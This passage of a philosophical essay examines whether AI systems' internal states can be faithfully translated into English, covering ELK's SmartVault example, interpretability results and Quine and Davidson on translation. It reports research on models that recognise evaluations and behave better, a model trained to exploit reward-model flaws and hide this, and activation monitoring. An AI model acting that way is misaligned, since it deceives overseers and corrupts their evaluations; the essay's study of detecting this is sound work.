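If machines have no beliefs, perhaps because belief requires consciousness or understanding, a log of their beliefs would be a fiction. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining generalized attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He similarly describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in the abstract of a Simons Foundation seminar talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) respond to the objection more directly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

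The weaker notion is enough for ELK, which needs only a state that varies with the facts and helps to explain the predictor's forecasts. But a lower standard for belief doesn't make a belief's content any easier to identify. A thermostat's internal state correlates with both the temperature of the room and the temperature of the thermostat itself, and calling that state a quasi-belief doesn't determine which of the two it is about.

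### Two logs for one chess move

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that thought logging inherits the indeterminacy of radical interpretation. In Davidson's tradition, a system's attitudes are those that make best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible sets might do this equally well, and a log of the system's attitudes would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

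An interpreter could reverse the chess program's log, for example, much as one could reinterpret Karl as betting in order to lose money. The new log would record the goal of losing and the judgement that moving the queen to f8 will lose. Internal access helps because engineers can check when the state behind the judgement becomes active. If this happens mostly in positions where the move leads to a win, the principle of information favours the original log.

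This kind of answer is compatible with the abstract's conclusion that we must either give up the interpretivist approach or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes. Chalmers has not committed himself to interpretivism, and lists causal and informational theories beside it. The abstract therefore identifies a real gap in the project, but gives no example of two logs that conflict even though each satisfies both information and use.

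### Why internals need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify which kind of attitude a state is. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. An electrician who is unsure whether a wire is live will treat it as live without believing that it is. A state of acceptance could also meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of coherence, uniformity and use. To tell the two apart, one has to change the evidence and the practical stakes, because a belief should respond to the evidence but stay the same when only the stakes change.

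They support this with a case from neuroscience. Researchers applied electrical signals to the whole body of weakly electric fish and mapped how the fish avoid jamming each other's signals. After watching fish hunt, the researchers realised that these signals mainly resemble communication, while prey produce much more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend observing behaviour while varying the prompts, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training.

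The example supports using behaviour to decide what to look for, but the researchers still had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism. Behaviour is a weaker substitute for looking inside in the SmartVault, where everything visible looks right in the dangerous cases.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Even people who accept information and use may hope that complete access to a network will leave only one account of what it is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and looked for every way to explain the network as a sequence of logic gates.

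Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. To interpret it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose which activations count as 1, so more than one explanation can arise.

| Inputs | Activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.5 | Counts as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. The researcher then has to interpret the next neuron consistently with the chosen threshold, and often more than one choice works.

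In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

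Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. These figures are undercounts, because the search left out circuits that used most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

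Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

These results are a serious problem for claims about which algorithm a network runs, but less of one for elicitation, because rival explanations of how a network computes can agree about what information it has. For example, the neuron in the table carries enough information to answer both "Is at least one input 1?" and "Are both inputs 1?", so a reporter could answer each question correctly without settling which gate the neuron implements.

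### Finding any algorithm in any network

Researchers often support a claim about a network's algorithm by swapping its internal states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses it, researchers replace the state that supposedly stores the first pair's result with the corresponding state from another input, and see whether the answer changes as it would under that algorithm.

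Single neurons rarely correspond to single steps of an algorithm, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map. For this network, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm, but the definition of a match also allows more complex maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is almost empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

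1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly under some map. The second assumption lets the map recover the whole input from the activations and compute the algorithm's steps itself. The third lets it set activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. Researchers would be attributing to the network a computation that the map performs, much as Putnam's constructed model makes a theory true by assigning referents to the theory's words to suit.

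The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. In small networks with random weights, their most powerful maps matched the pair-comparison algorithm on over 80% of interventions. They then trained maps on Pythia language models, using a task about names. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana receives it. The maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do this task. A trained model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the strongest map was nearly perfect throughout training.

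### Which restrictions make the claim informative?

Requiring the map to be linear helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear match improved roughly as the model learned the task, and became nearly perfect only when training was complete. But networks may store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

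Linear maps can also make a model seem to follow a rule that it doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". They still found a linear map under which a language model seemed to obey it. The model's activations had one direction that separated men from women and another that changed the verb from singular to plural. The map joined the two, so swapping the gender changed the verb, although the model does not normally use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

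They found a similar problem with a much more plausible feature, the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers. A map let them control the tens digit of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. But when they deleted the part of the activations that the map had identified, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently didn't need that part to add, though it might have compensated for the loss. Deleting a supposed representation is therefore a useful further check, but not a conclusive one.

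Another check is to test a map on new kinds of cases. In the name task, Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear maps worked on new sentences but failed on names absent from training. A map that has learned the network's own method should work on those names too. For the SmartVault, this means testing a reporter on unfamiliar kinds of theft as well as new examples of familiar ones.

Researchers can also run their methods on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so the paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. An untrained network would also be a useful control for methods that translate activations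 into English, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. If a reporter finds beliefs about the diamond in an untrained predictor, its answers are not evidence of what a trained predictor knows.

These restrictions make a claim about a network's internal states much easier to refute, but someone must still judge what counts as an error. Geiger and colleagues adopt the requirement that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that checks whether two faces match fits the network on every other pair, but one that checks whether they match or are that pair fits it perfectly, and on this second interpretation the network has made no mistake. To call the answer a mistake, we have to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less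 well, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts better in other situations. The owner of the SmartVault would have to make the same judgement to decide whether the predictor has a false belief about the diamond or a true belief about something stranger.

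## What have trained translators of internal states shown?

Researchers have trained neural networks to translate the internal states of other networks, either into the states of a second network or directly into English. The translators most relevant to ELK learn without examples of correct translations, because nobody can supply such examples for information that a predictor has and people lack. If these translators work, the structure of a network's states may help select between translations that charity and simplicity could not decide between.

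### Translating between two networks

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, but two different models usually produce incompatible lists for the same passage. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator called vec2vec to convert one model's embeddings into another's. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from one model and embeddings of a million different passages from the other, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. Training imposed four requirements:

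- A translated embedding should look genuine to a separate network that tries to spot translations.
- An embedding carried into vec2vec's shared internal space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back again should also return unchanged.
- Translation should preserve how similar the embeddings are to one another.

A round trip can succeed even when the translation is wrong. A translator could turn cookery into law on the way out and law into cookery on the way back, and every embedding would return unchanged. Requiring the translator to preserve similarities catches this error, because gardening is closer to cookery than to law. When Jha and colleagues dropped either the round trip or the similarity requirement for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

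A translation counted as accurate if the correct embedding was the closest to it out of 8,192. Between models that embed only text, vec2vec was accurate 82% to 100% of the time. Untranslated embeddings did about as well for the models that share a base network, as some of these do. The results are more impressive for models with different base networks, where untranslated embeddings scored zero. The translations also carried meaning. An existing tool turned translated embeddings of company emails back into rough text, and for some pairs of models a language model judged that this text revealed information about up to 80% of the emails.

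Performance dropped on less familiar material. On medical records, translations between the models GTR and E5 were accurate 1% of the time in either direction. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, reached 35% at best, and some pairs involving CLIP scored close to zero. The SmartVault may face a similar problem, because its predictor learns from video while its owner asks questions in English.

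Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticised the method for needing a lot of computation and replaced it with a simpler one that did as well or better, using 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. Dar's method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, works out which clusters correspond, and then fits a near-rotation that maps one model's space onto the other's.

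### Why structure rules out most wrong matchings

Matching the clusters relies on how similar they are to each other. Suppose one model has clusters for cookery, gardening and law, and another has three unlabelled clusters, X, Y and Z. The similarities below are invented.

| Known clusters | Similarity | Unlabelled clusters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery and gardening | 0.6 | Y and Z | 0.6 |
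| Gardening and law | 0.2 | X and Z | 0.2 |
| Cookery and law | 0.1 | X and Y | 0.1 |

Only one of the six ways to match the clusters preserves all three similarities, and it pairs Y with cookery, Z with gardening and X with law. With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them, but also 190 similarities to preserve, and nearly every wrong matching will fail to preserve many of them. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) uses the same kind of search to match images with texts.

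In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that when embeddings have the same average and the same spread in every direction, averages and correlations cannot reveal which rotation connects two models, because every rotation leaves them unchanged. Finer structure, such as the arrangement of clusters, can reveal the rotation. For example, a cloud of points shaped like a whale fits its outline in only one position, whereas a disc looks the same however far we turn it.

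All this assumes that different models arrange their contents in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that these arrangements become more alike as models become more capable. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity just because they are wider and have more layers to compare. After correcting for this, it finds little evidence that the overall layout converges, though models still tend to agree about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of overall layout and of close neighbours differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026)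 that the correction itself can remove evidence that the overall layout converges, so whether it does remains an open question.

The dispute matters because a rotation preserves every distance. If two models' embeddings had only close neighbours in common, no rotation would map one exactly onto the other. The success of vec2vec and Dar's method suggests that text models share more than that. The same seems to be true of embeddings of people's brain scans. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without any paired data can translate between embeddings of scans taken while different people looked at natural images.

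### Ambiguities that more data cannot remove

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out when translation without paired examples is possible in principle. Their method considers many possible translators and picks the one whose output is the most plausible English, according to a language model or similar source.

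One of their examples uses the three Welsh sentences "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". The English speaker knows that sharks eat sharks and salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". There are 24 ways to match the three Welsh nouns to different animals, but only one fits what the speaker knows. Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" must mean shark. "Eog" is then salmon, the only other animal the speaker knows sharks eat, and "bennog" is herring.

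Now suppose that sharks also eat tuna, tuna also eat herring, and Welsh speakers say so. "Eog" could then mean either salmon or tuna, and so could the Welsh word for tuna. The two animals have the same relations to all the others, so swapping the two translations would fit the sentences equally well. Hearing these sentences more often would not help us tell which word means which, but learning that only tuna eat squid would.

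The theory puts a number on this. Let *n* be the number of English animals, *r* the number in the other language, *d* the average number of relations per English animal, α the extent to which the two languages agree about who eats what, and *m* the number of sentences heard. With 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

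Adding sentences shrinks only the part that contains *m*. The other part shrinks if the animals have more relations or the languages agree more. If agreement halves, each animal needs four times as many relations to keep that part the same. A rich language can therefore be easier to translate than a simple one, which is encouraging for large networks.

A consistent mistranslation also becomes harder to sustain as the subject matter grows. Suppose a translator of whale communication always renders "reef" as "ocean basin". A later remark about sea turtles then becomes implausible, because turtles do not live in deep basins. The translator could replace the turtles with something else, but would then have to adjust whatever else the whales say about them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect most bad translators to produce such inconsistencies eventually.

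These results do not refute Quine, because the theory assumes that a correct translation exists, namely the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would give. The theory also matches one vocabulary with another without settling what the words in either refer to. Quine's proxy functions change what words refer to but leave every sentence as it is, so richer structure cannot rule them out. Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings might converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

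### From activations to English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders put a network's activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The studied model reads a text, and the researchers record one activation from a middle or late layer.
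2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes an English explanation of a few paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstruction with a guess that always uses the average activation *h̄*:

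$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

The two copies need a "warm start" before this training, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense. The researchers show short texts to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and ask it to describe what a model reading each text would be thinking about as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises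 it to 0.6–0.8.

Claude writes the summaries from the text alone, without seeing the activation, so the verbalizer starts out as something like a human simulator, trained to say what an outside reader would infer. The main training might teach it to report more, but only if doing so improves the reconstruction.

An explanation can improve reconstruction without being true or even intelligible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective constrains" an explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation to the content" of the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To keep the explanations in sensible English, they rely on the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier style.

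### Starting from false summaries

Other researchers used Anthropic's published code to test how much depends on Claude's summaries. They trained several autoencoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, varying only the summaries.

In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its explanations, but the main training removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. Explanations have a limited length, so words that are the same for every activation take up space that could be used to improve the reconstruction. This kind of training removes irrelevant additions like "and 2 + 2 = 4" well, whereas Davidson's requirement that T-sentences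 be laws could not exclude them.

The main experiment instead used false statements that varied with the text. The researchers told Claude to work out what a model would be thinking about and then write related nonsense. For a text advertising a workshop in Amsterdam on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the text had listed exactly four required materials, including glue and silk.

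When training was finished, the researchers ran this autoencoder and one with ordinary summaries on 1,000 new texts. A more recent version of Claude split the explanations into separate claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
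| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. Training barely improved its truthfulness and made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. In support of this, an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also follow a pattern. If the verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when a text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can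 learn to treat those words as a sign of that topic.

### Are these rival translation manuals?

The two autoencoders resemble Quine's rival manuals. Both assign English sentences to the same activations and have almost the same reconstruction error, the standard used in training, yet anyone who accepted one's explanations would have to reject many of the other's. A developer who looked only at that error would have little reason to prefer either.

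But Quine's manuals have to fit all the evidence, and the score was only part of it. When the researchers compared the explanations with the original texts, they found that one autoencoder made far fewer true statements than the other. The result therefore shows underdetermination by a particular score, not indeterminacy. Quine also required rival manuals to agree about observation sentences, whereas these autoencoders disagree even about whether a text describes a book.

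Neither of them is a good manual, either. Both leave about 30% of the variance unexplained, and even the one with ordinary summaries made mostly false claims. Quine's thesis requires two translations that succeed completely and still conflict, so two that fail in different ways do not support it, particularly if much of their success comes from repeating the last word of the text.

The experiment more closely matches the model-theoretic problem that statements can easily be made true by choosing what their words mean. The reconstructor can assign its own meanings to the verbalizer's words, and an explanation may be accurate under those meanings. It misleads only someone who reads it as English, as the owner of the SmartVault would.

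A larger autoencoder may make more accurate claims. The one Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6 is right in about 64% of its claims about the theme of a text, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it reconstructs activations slightly less well than the small ones, with an FVE of 0.61. A higher reconstruction score therefore does not show which of two autoencoders makes more accurate claims.

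### Would the other tests catch a consistent mistranslation?

Anthropic supports the method with other tests besides reconstruction. We can judge those tests by whether they would reveal a simple systematic fault in an autoencoder. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" whenever the activation represents dogs and "dog" whenever it represents cats, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse the swap. The reconstruction could then be perfect despite this fault.

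To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is not in the choice of synonyms or the order of the paragraphs. But the swap would pass this test, because a reconstructor that takes "dog" to mean cats would probably take "chien" to mean cats as well. The test shows that the reconstructor responds to the words' ordinary meanings, but not that it connects those meanings to the right states.

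A much stronger test is to edit an explanation and observe the effect on the studied model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". In the explanation, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese, then reconstructed an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

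This would expose the swap. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the explanation would push the model towards dogs, since the faulty reconstructor has the words the wrong way round. The studied model took no part in the autoencoder's training, so there is no reason to expect it to share the autoencoder's private code. However, steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

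A second experiment avoids the objection that mentioning a mouse simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. The prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The behaviour depended on small details of the setup, however, and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

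Even a reliable version of this test would fail to catch a translation that confused two states with the same effects. If "the diamond is safe" and "the viewers will think the diamond is safe" changed the predictor's forecasts in the same way, editing the explanation could not show which one the activation represented.

The claims that matter most for safety are about what a model believes but does not say. Anthropic used its autoencoder to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For each conversation, the researchers read explanations at 50 randomly chosen points in the model's response and looked for any sign of suspicion. They found signs in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test. They also found signs in 4% of ordinary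 coding sessions, which amounted to two conversations, both about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tried to change its beliefs. When they made the prompts more realistic, signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they rewrote. Adding an activation pattern associated with being tested increased these signs, and subtracting it reduced them. An autoencoder that used "this is a test" for some unrelated state would probably have failed these checks.

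A mistranslation might have gone undetected if it was closely related to the correct translation. For example, a model can represent that a prompt resembles an exam question without believing that anyone is examining it, and more realistic wording would weaken both states. The researchers tried to exclude mere descriptions of a prompt's format, and their automated grader agreed with their own judgements in 97% of 186 cases. This agreement shows that the grader read the English as people would, but not that the English was a correct translation. The researchers regard the measure as useful for comparing evaluations, and do not treat it as an estimate of how strongly the model believes anything.

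Anyone who checked the explanations against the original text would catch the swap immediately, at least when the text is about cats or dogs. The false-summary experiment exposed its autoencoder this way. In Anthropic's checks, true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring words, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction more. These are helpful rules of thumb, but they come from claims that people can verify. Using them to judge claims about a model's beliefs means assuming that they still hold where people can't check, which is also what we assume when we trust a reporter because it passed its tests in ordinary scenes.

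The most persuasive successes are explanations that led to a discovery someone could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. A consistent mistranslation would be very unlikely to lead to a correct guess about the training data.

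A planned audit gave a similar result. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed flaws in the systems that score AI responses. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide this. AI agents using the autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the study. This comes closer to eliciting latent knowledge than identifying a text's theme does. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so the study was also part of the verbalizer's training history.

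### Whose knowledge does the translator report?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so its answers may come from what it learned in training rather than from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods for this problem. They define privileged information as information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The first method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model and prompts the model about it, without further training. The second, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), trains a model to answer questions about activations.

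They first tested the methods on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text, without any activations. On Ministral 8B, reading the text did better than either method. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has extracted any information from a network's activations.

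Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the activations. A model that read only the reconstructed text matched LIT on most of the tasks. In the SmartVault, a verbalizer that worked like this would recover the video from the predictor's activations and report what it concluded from watching it, so a verbalizer with human beliefs would be a human simulator.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people with imaginary countries, foods and games, and trained the studied model on these facts. Both methods scored zero on every kind of question when the verbalizers had not been trained on the facts. This result is hard to interpret alone, since the activations might not have contained the answers in any accessible form. When the researchers later trained the verbalizer on such facts too, its accuracy rose. More worryingly, it also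 gave more "correct" answers when the activations came from a model that had not been trained on the facts. In that test, LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question.

Each question in the larger set of invented facts had at most ten possible answers, so luck may account for some of this, but it is unlikely to explain 45%. The answers must have come mostly from the verbalizer, because the studied model had no such knowledge.

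These experiments used small models and did not include natural language autoencoders, whose explanations have to preserve enough information to reconstruct the activation. But the autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model whose activations it describes, so the two usually have the same knowledge, and it is hard to tell which one's knowledge an explanation expresses. Repeating the test with an autoencoder whose verbalizer has more knowledge than the studied model would help to settle this. The false-summary experiment gives some reason for concern, because good reconstruction there still allowed a great deal of invention.

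Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, nevertheless reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring what they write may miss more. This is also one reason the team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could help within 18 months.

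## What if no human sentence expresses the machine's concept?

A reporter that answers in English can report only what an English sentence can express. The predictor may sort situations in ways people have no words for, and even a perfect translator could not put those distinctions into English. Davidson argued in 1974 that we could never have grounds for thinking someone else's concepts were radically different from our own. If his argument covers machines, the owner of the SmartVault need not worry about a wholesale failure of translation.

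### Could there be a language that nobody could translate?

Davidson argues against conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise experience with different systems of concepts, which may not be translatable into each other. He associates each such system, or conceptual scheme, with a language, and holds that two speakers have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails, completely or in part.

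A quick argument against complete failure of translation is that any evidence we cannot interpret an activity in our language is also evidence that it is not speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but wants a better reason for it, which he finds in the connection between speech and belief. People who assert that perseverance keeps honour bright present themselves as believing it. An observer who could not translate their words could hardly credit them with such a specific belief, and without beliefs and intentions like these, their sounds would not be assertions.

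Perhaps we could identify something as a language without translating it, by whether it organises the world. Davidson replies that we can only organise things that have parts. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet and not its contents. A language that organised events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe would have to pick out those events, and so would be very like ours.

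Another suggestion is that a language fits experience, meaning that its sentences agree with all possible evidence. Davidson argues that this adds nothing to saying that the sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he denies that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on Tarski's requirement that a theory of truth pair each sentence with a translation. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the requirement applies to languages we can already translate and so does not show that a sentence must be translatable to be true.

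Partial failure of translation is easier to make sense of. A foreign word may apply to a group of things that no English word or phrase picks out. We can recognise this gap if we understand most of the surrounding words and agree about which objects we are discussing. But the more we rely on shared beliefs to locate the gap, the less radical the difference becomes. Davidson adds that no evidence forces us to treat the remaining difference as one of concepts rather than opinion.

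### Thoughts beyond our reach

Thomas Nagel gave the standard objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, there would still be truths that no one could grasp, and a philosopher who denied this would be wrong. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we cannot.

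Davidson's paper suggests a reply. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. We know that the Saturnians are translating only because they seem to tell us so, and we might have misunderstood them, so this doesn't establish that there is a language beyond our reach. We can be sure that adults understand something the nine-year-olds do not because we are adults ourselves, but we have no comparable position from which to judge what lies beyond our own understanding.

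The reply is convincing about what we could recognise, but it answers Nagel's claim about what might exist only if we again accept Davidson's doubtful premise that an interpreter could recover everything there is to thought.

Unlike the Saturnians, machines can also provide evidence through their predictions. If a predictor correctly forecasts the outcome of a theft that baffles every human expert, its success is a reason to think it has captured something about the theft, whether or not anyone can translate it. Davidson could object that forecasting is not the same as speaking a language, but ELK does not require the predictor to speak, and his argument cannot rule out informative internal states that no English sentence expresses.

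It works better against the idea that a machine inhabits a world of its own. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses it to criticise M. Beatrice Fazi's proposal that a language model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world from text. Denson argues that the model's words are about the same world as ours. Likewise, the SmartVault's predictor and owner have the same vault as their subject, even if they divide it up differently.

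### Physics, sociology and mess

How much a shared subject helps depends on the ontology mismatch, the difference between the AI's categories and ours. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch.

The AI may use a deeper physics than people do. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI models only atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. Davidson's argument applies well here, because the two sides agree about the objects and differ only over what makes them up. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of mismatch makes useful examples but is unlikely in practice. They also expect it to be unusually easy to handle, since scientists are good at working out how new structures give rise to familiar ones.

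The AI may instead use higher abstractions that people lack. It might predict the next century from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual wants or believes. Its principles still imply predictions about what individuals will say, which people can check. That is enough common ground for Davidson's argument to rule out a total failure of translation, but he allows that particular words may have no equivalent, so any given principle may have no translation. The practical danger also remains, because if the predictor doesn't already represent individual beliefs, training may more easily produce a human simulator than a reporter that derives those beliefs from the principles.

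Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones. A predictor might mix its rules for reasoning with its information about the world, or work directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. They point out that researchers recognise some of the structure inside large language models but cannot make sense of much of the rest. They also accept that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

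Davidson's argument does not apply to this last kind. His interpreter begins with sentences that a speaker holds true, and a tangle of correlations may contain nothing that corresponds to a sentence. Davidson could conclude that the predictor has no conceptual scheme at all. But the correlations might still determine whether the forecast video shows a diamond, and the owner would still want to know what they imply about the real one.

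### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

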